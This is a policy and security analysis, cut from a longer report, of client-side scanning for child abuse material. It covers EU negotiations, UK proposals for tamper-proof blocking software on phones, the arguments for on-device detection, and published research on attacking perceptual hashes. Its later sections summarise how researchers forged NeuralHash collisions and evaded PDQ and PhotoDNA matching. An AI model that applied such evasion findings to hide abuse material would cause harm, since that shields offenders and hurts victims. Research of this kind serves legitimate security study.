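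Meister reports that governments have "considerable doubts" about whether targeted orders would be useful, because police can already demand a suspect's data from the company and examine it themselves. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, adds that the Council does not want companies to find less abuse material than they do now, which might happen if they searched only selected users. Both points are reasonable, and much of what untargeted scanning finds presumably belongs to people nobody suspected beforehand.

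Some of the other evidence is weaker. According to anoni.net's summary of a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, Spain's representative said that Spanish organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. If outsiders could find the videos, many were probably public, and the negotiators disagree much less about searching public content.

Parliament's case is mainly legal. Markéta Gregorová, who negotiates for the Greens, told Rudl that any text permitting mass surveillance would be illegal and would fail in court. The Council's lawyers partly agree. They objected to the 2026 compromise too, because it still involved a general search of people's communications, though they saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content. According to the July interim law, permanent, indiscriminate monitoring of all users' communications interferes with their right to confidentiality.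 The law is justified partly by being temporary, which is a problem for governments that want to make the same arrangement permanent.

Parliament and the Council of the European Union also disagree about who should issue detection orders. In September they were still negotiating whether it should be courts or administrative authorities. Parliament wants the authorities that apply the law to be functionally independent, and the Council refuses because in some countries the police would do this work. A similar dispute over orders to remove or block material had gone more smoothly. After their fourth trilogue in May, Parliament was open to further discussion of who should issue removal orders.

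The sixth trilogue, on 29 September, produced a deal on the EU Centre's tasks but not on private messages. It also introduced "search plans", in which companies would apparently set out their detection technology and safeguards against mistakes. Under the Council's proposal, a plan could cover "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, individual users. Germany's negotiators were unsure what the term meant. *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) summarises the Council's account of the meeting, in which the Irish chair conceded that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. Some governments opposed orders against specific users, and others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning.

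By November at least nine governments wanted voluntary scanning to cover known images, new images and grooming, according to the German cable. France and Hungary called grooming a red line. France also described excluding encrypted messages as a concession the governments had already made to Parliament. The Irish chair had found common ground with Parliament's lead negotiator, Javier Zarzalejos, but not with the other political groups' negotiators, and considered bypassing them to approach the group leaders. Ireland denied having contacted the leaders.

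The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December. In *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, the campaigner Breyer (2026) expected them to vote on a new mandate and noted that nearly 600 scientists had urged the EU to drop indiscriminate scanning. Reuter confirmed late that afternoon that the meeting had taken place but did not report a result. By then, the options under discussion included permanent voluntary scanning and broader detection orders. Critics said this combination was no compromise, because targeted searches would supplement mass scanning rather than replace it. The next trilogue is scheduled for 8 December. If it fails, the interim law still runs until April 2028.

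### What kind of precedent this is

The EU has never obliged a company to scan its users' messages. The Commission's proposed mandate stopped covering encrypted messages before anyone had built the scanner it implied, so the episode provides no evidence of how well such a scanner would have worked. It does show that a duty to inspect everyone's encrypted messages could not win a sufficient majority in the Council, even to fight child abuse, which every government involved wants to stop. The permission to scan unencrypted messages has been much more durable. It began as a temporary measure, lapsed once, came back within four months, and may become permanent.

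The resulting legal protection covers communications, so it would not automatically extend to AI models. A file of model weights on a hard drive is not a message unless the owner sends it to someone. Another rule in the ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before anyone reads information stored on a person's device, and neither interim law suspended it. But member states can restrict that rule by national law to fight crime, so a government that criminalized possession of a model might be able to permit scanning for it without consent.

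The governments' objection to targeted orders applies more directly to AI models. If police suspect someone of having a banned model, they can seek a warrant and examine the computer. A scanner on every device would add most where nobody is under suspicion, but Parliament and the Council's lawyers have resisted searches of people who are not under suspicion.

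## Britain's move to require detection software in phones and tablets

In September 2026, while the EU was debating what messaging companies may search, the British government promised a law requiring phones and tablets to block users from taking, sending or viewing nude images until they proved they were adults. The software would block the image without reporting it to anyone, whereas Apple's photo check and the EU's detection orders would both have led to reports. It would also be part of the operating system, which runs the device and all its apps, rather than part of a messaging service.

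### An older power over online services

Section 121 of Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 already lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order an online service to use "accredited technology" to find CSAM in private messages as well as public posts. Ofcom or a body it appoints accredits a tool by certifying that it meets minimum accuracy standards approved by a minister.

The act makes no exception for end-to-end encryption, so an order to an encrypted messaging service could in effect require client-side scanning. In September 2023 a minister told the House of Lords that Ofcom would issue such an order only where scanning was technically feasible, but the government kept the power. Ofcom could not order scanning until the accuracy standards existed, and it was still consulting on them in early 2025.

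The power covers online services but not the companies that make phones or operating systems. Lord Stevenson, who worked on the act, told the Lords in March 2026 that "we did not look at technology in the hardware side at all", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), which reproduces the official record.

### Lord Nash's amendment, clause by clause

Lord Nash, a Conservative peer, tried to fill that gap through the Crime and Policing Bill, which also made it an offence to possess a tool made for generating abuse images. His first attempt would have covered phones and tablets and "in due course" all devices, as Parallel Parliament's *All 4 Lord Nash contributions to the Crime and Policing Act 2026* records. A later, more careful version, Amendment 239A, appears in an amendment paper of 27 February 2026 for the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*.

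Subsection 1 gave ministers 12 months to make regulations binding manufacturers, importers and distributors. It put no duty on owners, so someone who managed to remove the software would not have broken any rule in the amendment.

The main requirement, in subsection 2, was that every phone or tablet supplied for use in the UK have "tamper-proof system software" that was "highly effective" at preventing people from recording, transmitting or viewing CSAM on it. The amendment defined neither phrase. A new picture cannot be on a list of known images, so the software would have needed a classifier, which would have been difficult to build. The amendment's definition of CSAM included indecent photographs of anyone under 18, artificial images that resemble photographs, and some drawings, so the classifier would have had to judge the age of the person in the picture.

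Nash told the Lords that the problem was "not the technology" but reaching 99% accuracy with under 1% false positives, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*. This distinction is odd because error rates are central to judging the technology. He said everyone he had consulted was confident that companies could do it, but gave no test results. He also accepted that it is sometimes hard to tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old, and suggested that the government might start with younger children.

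Subsection 3 treated the requirement as a security rule under the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, so a phone without the scanner would have counted as an insecure product. The act covers problems such as easily guessed default passwords on internet-connected products. Under it, the authorities can stop sales, order recalls, and fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Unlike the existing rules, which protect a device's owner from outsiders, this one would have restricted the owner.

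The first part of subsection 4 let ministers add any other kind of device "which may be used to record, transmit or view CSAM", a description that fits laptops, desktop computers and games consoles. Subsection 5 required both Houses of Parliament to approve the original regulations. It is less clear that they would have had to approve an extension to other devices, because ministers would have made it under a power in those regulations rather than under subsection 1.

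The second part, which Nash added in this version, dealt with privacy. It required software that "does not, and cannot be used to" collect, keep, copy or send data outside the device, or identify the user. This is stricter than an ordinary privacy promise because the software must also be incapable of doing these things.

### What the Lords decided

The Lords debated the amendment on 2 March 2026. Lord Davies of Gower, speaking for the Conservative opposition, supported the aim but doubted that the amendment was workable. He argued that determined offenders modify operating systems and could also buy devices overseas, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, agreed that nudity detection on a device could be effective but wanted more work to show it was feasible. Nash accepted the minister's commitment and withdrew the amendment without a vote. The bill has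 since become law without it.

Hanson had referred to a different aim. In its strategy on violence against women and girls, the government said it wanted to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images. A nudity filter for this purpose requires the age of the person using the phone, because adults may lawfully look at pictures of other naked adults. It does not have to estimate the age of the person in the picture.

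### The three-month deadline

Jess Phillips resigned as a Home Office minister in May, partly over the prime minister's indecision on this issue, according to privacyx's *Scanning the Screen*. On 8 June the prime minister, Keir Starmer, gave Apple and Google three months to block nude images on children's devices. If they did not act, the UK Government's *New plans to stop children taking, sharing or viewing nude images* threatened a law with fines and, as a last resort, possibly criminal liability for executives. The request covered phones and tablets already in use as well as new ones. The companies were not to collect any data.

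Apple had already introduced age checks for British iPhone users and turned on its safety features for anyone who had not shown they were over 18. The government objected that Apple's nudity detection did not cover the camera, search, or other companies' messaging apps. It also complained that existing filters often only blurred pictures.

In the Commons that day, the Conservative spokesman Peter Fortune asked about old phones, saying 90% of 12-year-olds have hand-me-downs (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Baroness Lloyd, a technology minister, told the Lords the next day that a parent would only need to reset the phone before handing it down. Lord Young of Acton, who runs the Free Speech Union, asked her about client-side scanning. She replied that the plan was "not about threats to privacy" and that adults could switch the filter off after proving their age (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Her answer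 shows that the government does not plan to inspect the pictures of adults who pass the age check, but the filter would still be client-side scanning for everyone else.

The government cited HarmBlock, made by the British company SafeToNet, as evidence that blocking was achievable. SafeToNet's chairman calls it "tamperproof". Muir points out in *The evangelicals who want to control kids' mobile phones* that only one phone on the market comes with it, the HMD Fuse, which has a specially built operating system. HarmBlock is therefore reasonable evidence that a company can build such a phone, but much weaker evidence that one filter could work on every Android phone and iPhone in the country.

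### The promise of legislation in September

By the time the deadline expired, Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer as prime minister. The culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the Commons on 8 September that Apple and Google had offered "significant commitments", including blocking rather than blurring nude images on children's devices. According to Nandy, in *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, these did not match the scale of the crisis, so the government would introduce a law. Her department published three principles for it the following day, in DCMS's *UK to have world's strongest online child safety laws* (2026):

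- The device must block nude images for under-18s across all its features, including the camera and other companies' apps.
- The filters must be on by default, so that parents don't have to do anything.
- The only way to lift the block should be for an adult to pass a robust age check.

Under the third principle, the phone would treat every user as a child until they proved they were an adult, so an adult who refused the check or had no suitable document would keep the filter. ISPreview notes that people can set up a phone offline, and that someone replacing a stolen phone may not have identification or a payment card. The three principles don't repeat June's condition that companies collect no data, and an age check requires some evidence about the user.

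The government has not published a bill. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK law for device-level child protections now in the works*, reports that officials had been told to start drafting one but had no timetable. Nandy said she would reconsider whether a law was necessary if the companies acted first. AppleInsider's *UK repeats demands for child safety features that Apple already made* (2026) argues that Apple's tools were already robust and would expand with iOS 27, its new phone software. But Stanciuc (2026), in *UK will force Apple and Google to block nude images for kids*, cites a Bloomberg report that neither Apple nor Google yet blocked users from taking or sending nude images across the whole device.

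| | Online Safety Act power | Amendment 239A | September 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act? | Online services | Makers, importers and distributors of devices | Major technology companies, and possibly apps |
| What must the software find? | Mainly CSAM | CSAM | Any nudity |
| Whose content does it check? | The service's users | Everyone's | Anyone who has not passed an age check |
| Can an adult turn it off? | No | No | Yes |
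| Legal status | Law since 2023 | Nash withdrew it in March 2026 | No bill yet |

### The campaign to cover every phone

In November the campaign returned to Nash's broader aim when Phillips, now a backbencher, publicly called for device-level scanning. In *Former minister calls for device-level spyware on Britons' phones* (2026), Big Brother Watch called the idea "experimental AI spyware" and said it was not a serious way to tackle abuse. By 1 December some 50 Labour MPs were reportedly calling for technology companies to stop phone and tablet users from opening abuse images. According to Lynch's *UK Government considering blocking child sexual abuse images on all smartphones* (2026), Nandy said the government was considering requiring blocking software on all smartphones.

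The broader requirement is only under consideration, and the September commitment still covers only nudity and unverified users. Child-safety groups had treated the two proposals separately. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Collective recommendations for tackling online CSEA* (2026) recommended "introducing" nudity blocking on children's devices but only "considering" mandatory detection of CSAM on all devices. Verifying a user's age would not justify turning off CSAM detection, because no adult has a right to view the material. The scanner would therefore have to run permanently on all phones, including those of people with a strong reason to remove it.

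### What "tamper-proof" would demand

Modern phones already contain much of the necessary technology. When an iPhone starts, it first runs a small program stored permanently in its chip. This program checks that Apple has signed the next piece of software before running it. That software checks the next piece in the same way, up to the operating system. Engineers call this a locked or verified boot process.

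Apple signs a cryptographic hash of its software with a secret key, and the phone checks the signature with a related public key, which cannot create signatures. If the owner deleted a scanner from the operating system, the hash would change, the signature would no longer match, and the phone would refuse to start the altered system. The phone would also have to reject genuine versions that predate the scanner, because Apple signed those too. These checks would not affect a phone that never installs the update containing the scanner.

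Some Android phones, including Google's Pixels, let their owners unlock the boot process and install a replacement operating system, such as GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for privacy and security. A replacement system need not include the scanner, so a strict tamper-proof rule would force makers to remove the unlocking option or accept only replacement systems with an approved scanner and a signature from someone legally responsible for it.

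The scanner also needs access to every picture. To cover all apps without each developer's cooperation, it would have to check pictures as they come from the camera and just before they appear on the screen, when they are not end-to-end encrypted.

No maker can promise that software is literally "tamper-proof." People have repeatedly found flaws that let them run unapproved software on iPhones, and Apple has had to keep fixing them. A regulator would probably have to settle for software that most people cannot remove. That might be good enough for a filter on a 12-year-old's phone, but Davies's objection about modified systems and foreign purchases applies much more strongly to a scanner meant to stop adult offenders.

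These locks restrict the owner but not the maker, who holds the signing key and could turn a blocking scanner into a reporting one. The maker could isolate the scanner from the internet, but a later signed update could undo that. Software that a company can update therefore seems unlikely to satisfy Nash's demand that it "cannot be used to" send data elsewhere. Auditors could check each version and courts could punish a breach, but those safeguards are legal rather than technical.

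### From phones to general-purpose computers

A general-purpose computer runs whatever program its owner gives it. Most personal computers have a feature called Secure Boot, which resembles a phone's locked start-up, but owners can usually turn it off or add their own signing keys. People who use Linux, a free operating system, can also change its source code and build their own version. Britain's existing product-security rules exempt most desktops and laptops, but ministers could have used the power in subsection 4 to bring them under the scanning requirement.

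A tamper-proof rule for these machines would have to remove those choices. Somebody would need to approve each operating system, including the many versions of Linux that volunteers maintain, and do so again after each change to a protected part. The rule would also need to assign responsibility for computers that customers assemble from separately bought parts or buy without an operating system. Companies already sell powerful computers on such terms, since games consoles normally run only software that their makers have approved. But console buyers mostly want to play games, while programmers and scientists need to run code that nobody has approved in advance.

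Britain's current plan covers phones and tablets, which are already the most locked-down devices. Extending it to the desktops and laptops best suited to running downloadable AI models would mean locking down machines that their owners can now largely control.

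## The case for inspection on the device

People who want detection software in phones argue that child sexual abuse material is widespread, that encryption stops companies from finding it, and that a phone could look for it without revealing anything else its owner keeps there. Child-protection organisations make most of this case in public. The most detailed technical defence comes from Ian Levy, then technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and Crispin Robinson, a senior cryptanalyst at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. They wrote in a personal capacity and were not setting out government policy.

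### Abuse that companies no longer find

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, searches the web for abuse images and works to get them taken down. In 2025 it assessed 451,210 reports and confirmed that 311,610 of them contained abuse material or led to it, according to the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*. NCMEC, the American clearinghouse, received 21.3 million reports that year, and those from companies contained 61.8 million files, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Many of the files were copies, with only about half of the 29.4 million images being distinct, and one child's pictures have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

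Supporters of scanning on the device say each copy of an abuse image does further harm, even if the police caught the abuser long ago. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Benjamin, who backed Lord Nash's amendment on detection software, told the Lords that survivors catch a stranger's eye in the street and wonder whether he has seen the pictures.

The huge totals are a poor measure of how useful the reports are to the police. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) traces the 2021 reports from NCMEC, which received 29.4 million worldwide, to Britain's National Crime Agency, which received 102,842 of them. Some of these concerned adult pornography, cartoons or pictures that had gone viral. The agency sent 20,038 to investigators, and company reports led the police to arrest or formally interview over 6,500 people and protect over 8,700 children. Levy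 and Robinson admit that the records don't show how many convictions depended on a company's report.

Meta began encrypting Messenger end to end in December 2023. Incidents reported to NCMEC then fell from 36.2 million in 2023 to 29.2 million in 2024, after NCMEC's adjustment for a new way of grouping reports. NCMEC told a US Senate committee that Facebook's encryption was the "likeliest factor", according to the NZ Herald. An earlier fall had a clearer cause. When voluntary scanning lost its legal basis in the EU in December 2020, reports concerning EU countries dropped by about 58% until the interim law restored that basis, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Together, the two falls are good evidence that companies report much less when they stop looking, though they don't show whether abuse became more or less common.

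It is less clear how much of the trade takes place on encrypted services. The IWF's *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025) cites a survey of more than 30,000 offenders, many of whom said they chose encrypted apps because they thought they were less likely to be caught. But Benjamin also told the Lords that 77% of offenders had found abuse material on the open web, where encrypted messaging is not the obstacle to detection.

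### Judging each design against a particular harm

Levy and Robinson object to treating client-side scanning as one thing to accept or reject. They divide online child abuse into seven kinds of harm:

- children willingly exchanging nude pictures with each other
- people spreading an abuse image in disgust or as a joke
- offenders sharing images with each other
- offenders grooming children
- offenders talking one to one
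- offenders talking in groups
- offenders paying to watch and direct abuse over a live stream

A weakness that ruins a design for one kind of abuse may hardly matter for another. If offenders can disable a scanner, it won't do much to stop two of them swapping pictures. In a grooming case, though, one of the phones belongs to the child, who is unlikely to have tampered with it. Levy and Robinson suggest running a language model entirely on the child's phone. If a conversation seems to be becoming dangerous, the software warns the child and suggests reporting it to a human moderator. The company doesn't see the messages unless the child agrees. A mistaken warning could still damage an innocent relationship, a risk they say needs more research.

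The right response also varies. Two teenagers who willingly exchange nude pictures may be breaking the law, but Levy and Robinson think the aim should be to educate them rather than prosecute them. A scanner that sent every such picture to the police would therefore be badly designed, even if it never misidentified one.

They also consider whether companies could examine only *metadata*, such as who contacts whom and how often, instead of message content. A new account that contacts many children and gets mostly rejections might belong to a groomer or a spammer. Police could hardly justify a search or an arrest with an unexplained score based on metadata, so Levy and Robinson think investigators need the illegal material itself. User reports help, but many abused children never make one.

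This is a good argument against rejecting every scanner because of one bad design. It does not show that any particular design is safe, and Levy and Robinson say that each design would need its own security and privacy analysis.

### What leaves the phone

Supporters also argue that scanning on the phone exposes less data than scanning on a server, because at most the matches leave the device. Apple's 2021 design would have kept the matches encrypted until their number reached a threshold. According to Levy and Robinson, the most private arrangement puts both the matching software and the list on the phone, but this also lets offenders study them. The alternative is to split the calculation between the phone and a server, as in Apple's design. Widely used products already do something similar to check whether a password has appeared in a leak.

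Whether this improves privacy depends on the comparison. A scanner on the phone reveals less than the old, unencrypted Messenger did, but more than an encrypted app that inspects nothing. Supporters usually compare it with the unencrypted app, because they see encryption without detection as removing an existing protection. Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, says in its *How Upload Prevention Protects Children Online* (2025) that companies can stop abuse images "without breaking encryption or compromising user privacy". The claim about encryption is true in the narrow sense that the scrambling stays intact, but the claim about privacy is clearly true only if the scanner never reports anything and never flags the wrong picture.

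Levy and Robinson are more guarded, calling the privacy risk manageable in most cases. They point out that services funded by advertising already learn a great deal about their users without reading messages. They also cite a 2021 survey by ECPAT, a child-protection network, of 9,410 adults in eight European countries. Over 75% of respondents thought detecting child abuse on a platform was at least as important as personal privacy, though this doesn't show how many of them would accept a scanner on their own phone.

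Phones and messaging apps already check some content. The IWF points to software that looks for malware in attachments, WhatsApp's warnings about suspicious links, and Instagram's blurring of nude images for under-18s. These examples show that an app can inspect something before encrypting it. Most of these checks, however, protect the phone's user, who has good reason to want them. Levy and Robinson answer that antivirus and fraud-detection tools sometimes incriminate a device's owner too, and that everyone benefits from not receiving unsolicited abuse images. They also suggest that offenders may benefit from being caught early, which is possible, although few offenders would choose to be caught.

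### Whether companies could build it

In its response to a British government consultation, the IWF (2026) said the main obstacle to safeguards in encrypted services was "will, not technical capability". The Marie Collins Foundation, a charity that supports victims, similarly argues in *Accountability where it belongs* that technology companies solve complex problems when they choose to prioritise them. Nash told the Lords that the technology could block even live streams, which often disappear before anyone can order their removal. He based this on conversations with regulators, experts and companies. He also declared that he had long invested in technology companies, and said he had introduced one developer to the government.

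The best evidence is that Apple, Google and Meta have all built nudity detectors that work inside encrypted conversations. The IWF infers that these companies could also detect new abuse images. That inference is nearly right for a phone known to belong to a child, because a nude picture that a child takes of themselves is usually illegal. On an adult's phone, the software would also have to estimate the age of the person in the picture.

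Blocking nudity on children's phones would deal with what the IWF reluctantly calls "self-generated" material, in which no abuser is physically present. Often somebody has groomed or blackmailed the child into making it. According to the IWF's *On-device nudity detection has 'powerful role to play'* (2026), 85% of the reports it confirmed in 2025 included at least one such image or video. When images and videos were counted individually, this material made up 25% of the criminal images and 45% of the criminal videos. These lower figures are still large, and they better indicate how much material a block on children's cameras might have prevented.

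### Blocking without reporting

Many supporters prefer a limited version that searches for one category of illegal material and reports nothing. Under the IWF's proposal, which it calls *upload prevention*, the app checks each picture against a list of confirmed abuse images before encrypting it, and blocks any match. Nash's amendment also ruled out reporting.

The IWF also wants the government to introduce blocking of abuse images on all devices. It would start with known images because matching them is highly accurate. At least two people review each image before the IWF adds it to its list, and the image must be criminal under British law. NCMEC requires at least three reviews. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, which use them voluntarily.

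| | Scanning on a server | Scanning on the phone, with reports | Blocking on the phone only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company read pictures that don't match? | Yes | No | No |
| Who learns of a match? | The company, then NCMEC and perhaps the police | The company, then NCMEC and perhaps the police | The user |
| Who checks for mistakes? | Human reviewers | Human reviewers | Nobody, unless the user can appeal |
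| Do the police get a lead? | Yes | Yes | No |

Blocking images without reporting them removes most of the fear that a phone will report its owner, but it also loses much of what made the argument from harm persuasive. The arrests and rescues that Levy and Robinson count came from reports. Blocking would produce no reports, so it would not replace those that NCMEC lost after Meta encrypted Messenger. It would still help stop old images from circulating, which matters to the survivors Benjamin described, and blocking nudity on children's phones could prevent some new images.

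Supporters of on-device inspection do not all want the same software. Levy and Robinson would normally let the user decide whether to report, but they think an app might report automatically after a highly reliable match or when a child seems to be in imminent danger.

The choice also affects how mistakes are caught. Levy and Robinson answer the objection that scanners flag innocent pictures by saying that a moderator at the company, then NCMEC and then the police normally check a match before anyone acts on it. None of them would see a picture that the phone blocked without reporting it. The user could appeal only by showing the picture to somebody, so a blocking scanner needs to be very accurate.

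### What the case depends on

Levy and Robinson say they concentrate on child abuse because it does great harm, crosses borders and meets "almost universal intolerance". Few other categories are as clearly defined, and even this one needs expert judgement in some cases. A list of known images helps because people decide the difficult cases before any phone checks for matches. But the list will miss new images, and the IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Growth in new material increases the pressure to use classifiers.

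The list also needs protection from tampering. Levy and Robinson accept that a government might pressure the charities that maintain it, and think it sensible to assume that at least one person managing these databases is sexually interested in children. They propose that the charities agree on a single list and publish a fingerprint of it, such as the root of a *Merkle tree*. With four images, a computer hashes each image, hashes the results in two pairs, and then hashes the two new results together to get the root. Changing any image changes the root. The system could then refuse to check a picture against any list whose root differed from the published one.

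The root, like the fingerprint Apple planned to publish, doesn't show whether the original list was sound. Levy and Robinson therefore also want outside auditors to inspect the images, which the law currently makes difficult. They expect the single list and the audits to be fairly easy to arrange, though neither existed when they wrote.

They say that perceptual hashing has an excellent accuracy record and that they know of no real-world attack on it in over a decade of wide use, although researchers have shown that current designs are vulnerable. That record comes from servers, where outsiders can't easily study the software, so it is weaker evidence about a scanner that anyone can examine on their own phone.

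Finally, the scanning software has to stay on the phone. Levy and Robinson expect some offenders to use modified apps, and suggest that companies could detect many of these by using the phone's hardware to verify the software it is running. They think a scanner is worth having even if some people evade it. As with Britain's tamper-proof rule, this argument is more convincing for a child's phone than for the phone of an adult determined to remove the scanner, for example to keep a banned AI model.

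## The case against: what security researchers found

Apple's 2021 plan prompted security researchers to ask whether a scanner on a phone could be safe or accurate. The fullest critique was *Bugs in our Pockets*, by Abelson and colleagues, including Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of modern cryptography. The paper concludes that no design would help the police substantially without putting law-abiding people at undue risk. It argues that a scanner on the device can reach data the owner never shared, that the same software can search for anything, that attackers have reason to target the scanner, and that anyone who owns the device can study the scanner.

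### Reaching what nobody has shared

A scanner on a phone can search files that the owner never sent to anyone. Abelson and colleagues therefore treat scanning everyone's device as a form of mass wiretapping, and argue that countries that prohibit mass wiretapping must also prohibit this scanning.

"Bugs in Our Pockets" judges client-side scanning against principles for police access to phones that the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published in 2019 with the help of former senior security officials. Under those principles, the police should have legal authorisation, such as a warrant, before they access a phone, and nobody should be able to turn the means of access into a tool for mass surveillance. A scanner that runs on every phone fails the authorisation requirement because it searches before anyone is under suspicion. A scanner that the police install on one suspect's phone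 under a court order could meet it.

The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020. Abelson and colleagues consider this expense a protection because it forces the police to choose their targets. Searching one more phone costs almost nothing once every phone has a scanner.

This part of the argument concerns what a scanner could reach, which is more than Apple proposed to check. A phone's operating system can already read the owner's files, since it searches them on request. The scanner adds a list written by outsiders and, in some designs, a way to report matches to them. The objection is therefore much stronger against a scanner that reports matches than against one that only blocks them.

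### One mechanism for any target

A perceptual hash is a string of digits whatever the picture shows, so someone could replace the list of abuse images with a list of protest photographs without changing the software. An update could also extend the search from pictures to text. Abelson and colleagues mention that Europol searches text for about 5,000 words, including slang for drugs and guns. They expect a scanner using such a list on everyone's phone to flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers.

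A scanner whose list consists mostly of genuine abuse images could still be used for surveillance. Hooda (2022), in *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance*, tested whether someone could use an image scanner to watch chosen places through the photographs people take there. Tampering with 5% of the list was enough to achieve surveillance rates above 40%. Making the scanner better at recognising altered abuse images also made it more useful for this kind of surveillance.

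Two Princeton researchers, Kulshrestha and Mayer, came to distrust the technique after building a version of it. *Identifying Harmful Media in End-to-End Encrypted Communication* describes their protocol, which let a messaging service match pictures against a list without reading its users' other content. It took about 27 seconds to check a picture against a million others, and it missed almost 17% of slightly altered copies. Their main worry, however, was that a service could swap in a list of any other content without its users knowing, and in August 2021 they warned in the *Washington Post* that this made such a system dangerous. Better cryptography would not remove that danger, since the protocol is supposed to keep the list secret from users.

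### The scanner as a target, and Green Dam

Security engineers use the term *trusted computing base* for all the hardware, software and people that could break a system's security by failing or turning dishonest. Scanning adds the scanner's code, the servers that update it, the organisation that compiles the list of content to scan for, and the employees of each. Abelson and colleagues cite Encrochat, a messaging app popular with drug dealers. French and Dutch police took over its update server and sent users a doctored version that made their messages easy to intercept. A criminal gang or a hostile government could try the same with a scanner's update server, and would reach far more people.

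The damage depends partly on where the scanner runs. A scanner inside one app covers only that app, while one in the operating system could read every app's data, record passwords and turn on the microphone. Apple chose a layer in between, with limited access to the rest of the phone.

An early warning came from China, which in 2009 ordered manufacturers to supply a filtering program called Green Dam with every new PC sold in the country. Green Dam was supposed to block pornography, but according to Abelson and colleagues, it also looked for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. In June 2009 three researchers, Scott Wolchok, Randy Yao and Alex Halderman, published an analysis showing that flaws in the program let any website a user visited take control of the computer. The government postponed the order at the end of that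 month.

Green Dam was badly written, and a competent company would probably make fewer mistakes. Abelson and colleagues think similar attacks on Apple's design would have been much less likely. But all large programs have flaws. Owners can delete an ordinary program if they hear it is dangerous, whereas a legally required, tamper-proof scanner would stay on the machine until its maker fixed it. Every other machine of that type would have the same flaw.

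Apple sends security updates even to five-year-old iPhones, but many Android manufacturers stop updating a phone once it is no longer on sale. A national scanning requirement would therefore put scanners on many phones with well-known security holes. Exempting those phones would give people who wanted to avoid the scanner a reason to buy less secure ones.

### What people learned by taking NeuralHash apart

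Putting the scanner on a phone gives an attacker a copy to experiment on. About two weeks after Apple announced its plan, outsiders extracted NeuralHash, Apple's image-fingerprinting algorithm, from existing iPhone software. Within 48 hours of the extracted algorithm being published, anonymous users had made innocent pictures with the same fingerprints as unrelated pictures they had chosen, and had released a tool for making more.

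Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, measured how often such attacks worked. They used 20,580 photographs of dogs in place of the list of abuse images, then tried to alter 10,000 unrelated photographs to match it and succeeded with 90.8%. Most of the altered photographs had patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous but often hard to notice.

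Hiding a listed picture was even easier. In three tests, Struppek and colleagues changed the fingerprints of 100%, 99.95% and 98.2% of the photographs, with alterations that people could hardly see. Apple's cryptography recognised only identical fingerprints, so changing one of the 96 digits was enough to prevent a match. Accepting near matches would not have solved this, because the researchers still succeeded every time when they required up to half the digits to change, with only a small loss of visual quality.

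The researchers also tested ordinary edits on about 1.28 million photographs. Moderate compression, which messaging apps commonly apply to pictures, changed only about 2% of the digits in a NeuralHash hash, but some other simple edits changed more than 30%. People might therefore be able to avoid detection without any technical knowledge.

The fingerprints also revealed a little about the pictures. A classifier given only the fingerprint chose the right category out of 85 in 8.8% of cases, compared with 1.2% for random guessing. Someone could learn little about a single photograph this way, but with the fingerprints of a whole photo library, they might learn roughly what its owner photographs.

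### Other hash functions

Weaknesses were not limited to NeuralHash, which was new. In *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks*, Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye (2021) tested five other hash functions, including Facebook's PDQ. They assumed that the attacker could obtain the fingerprint of any picture but did not know how the function worked. For each function, they ran the experiment ten times with 1,000 listed pictures each time. They evaded detection in every case except one, while keeping the pictures recognisable.

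A curator might respond by adding the altered pictures to the list. To see whether this would help, Jain and colleagues made 50 altered versions of each of 100 pictures. The versions' fingerprints differed so much that listing some of them would probably not catch new ones. The company could instead loosen the threshold for a match, but this would cause more false alarms. The researchers estimated that at the loosest PDQ threshold they tried, WhatsApp would wrongly flag about 1.6 billion of the 4.5 billion pictures its users shared each day.

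Levy and Robinson, the British defenders of scanning, had relied on the good record of perceptual hashing on company servers. Much of that record comes from PhotoDNA, whose design Microsoft has never published. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, worked out a mathematical description of a function that gave the same results as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. They used it to create false matches and avoid true ones in seconds or minutes on a laptop, with success rates at or close to 100%. They could also recover the rough shapes in a picture from its hash, which would be a particular problem if every phone carried a list of hashes of child abuse images.

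Researchers disagree about how robust perceptual hashes are. Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*, tested PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash and found them significantly robust, contrary to earlier studies. Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, found that PhotoDNA withstood compression well but some other common edits less well. These results depend on how much the attacker knows and how much visible damage to the picture the researchers accept. Deryck and colleagues' work is more relevant to scanning on phones because it shows what an attacker can do with detailed knowledge of the hash function, which a phone's owner has a good chance of acquiring.

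### Errors without an attacker

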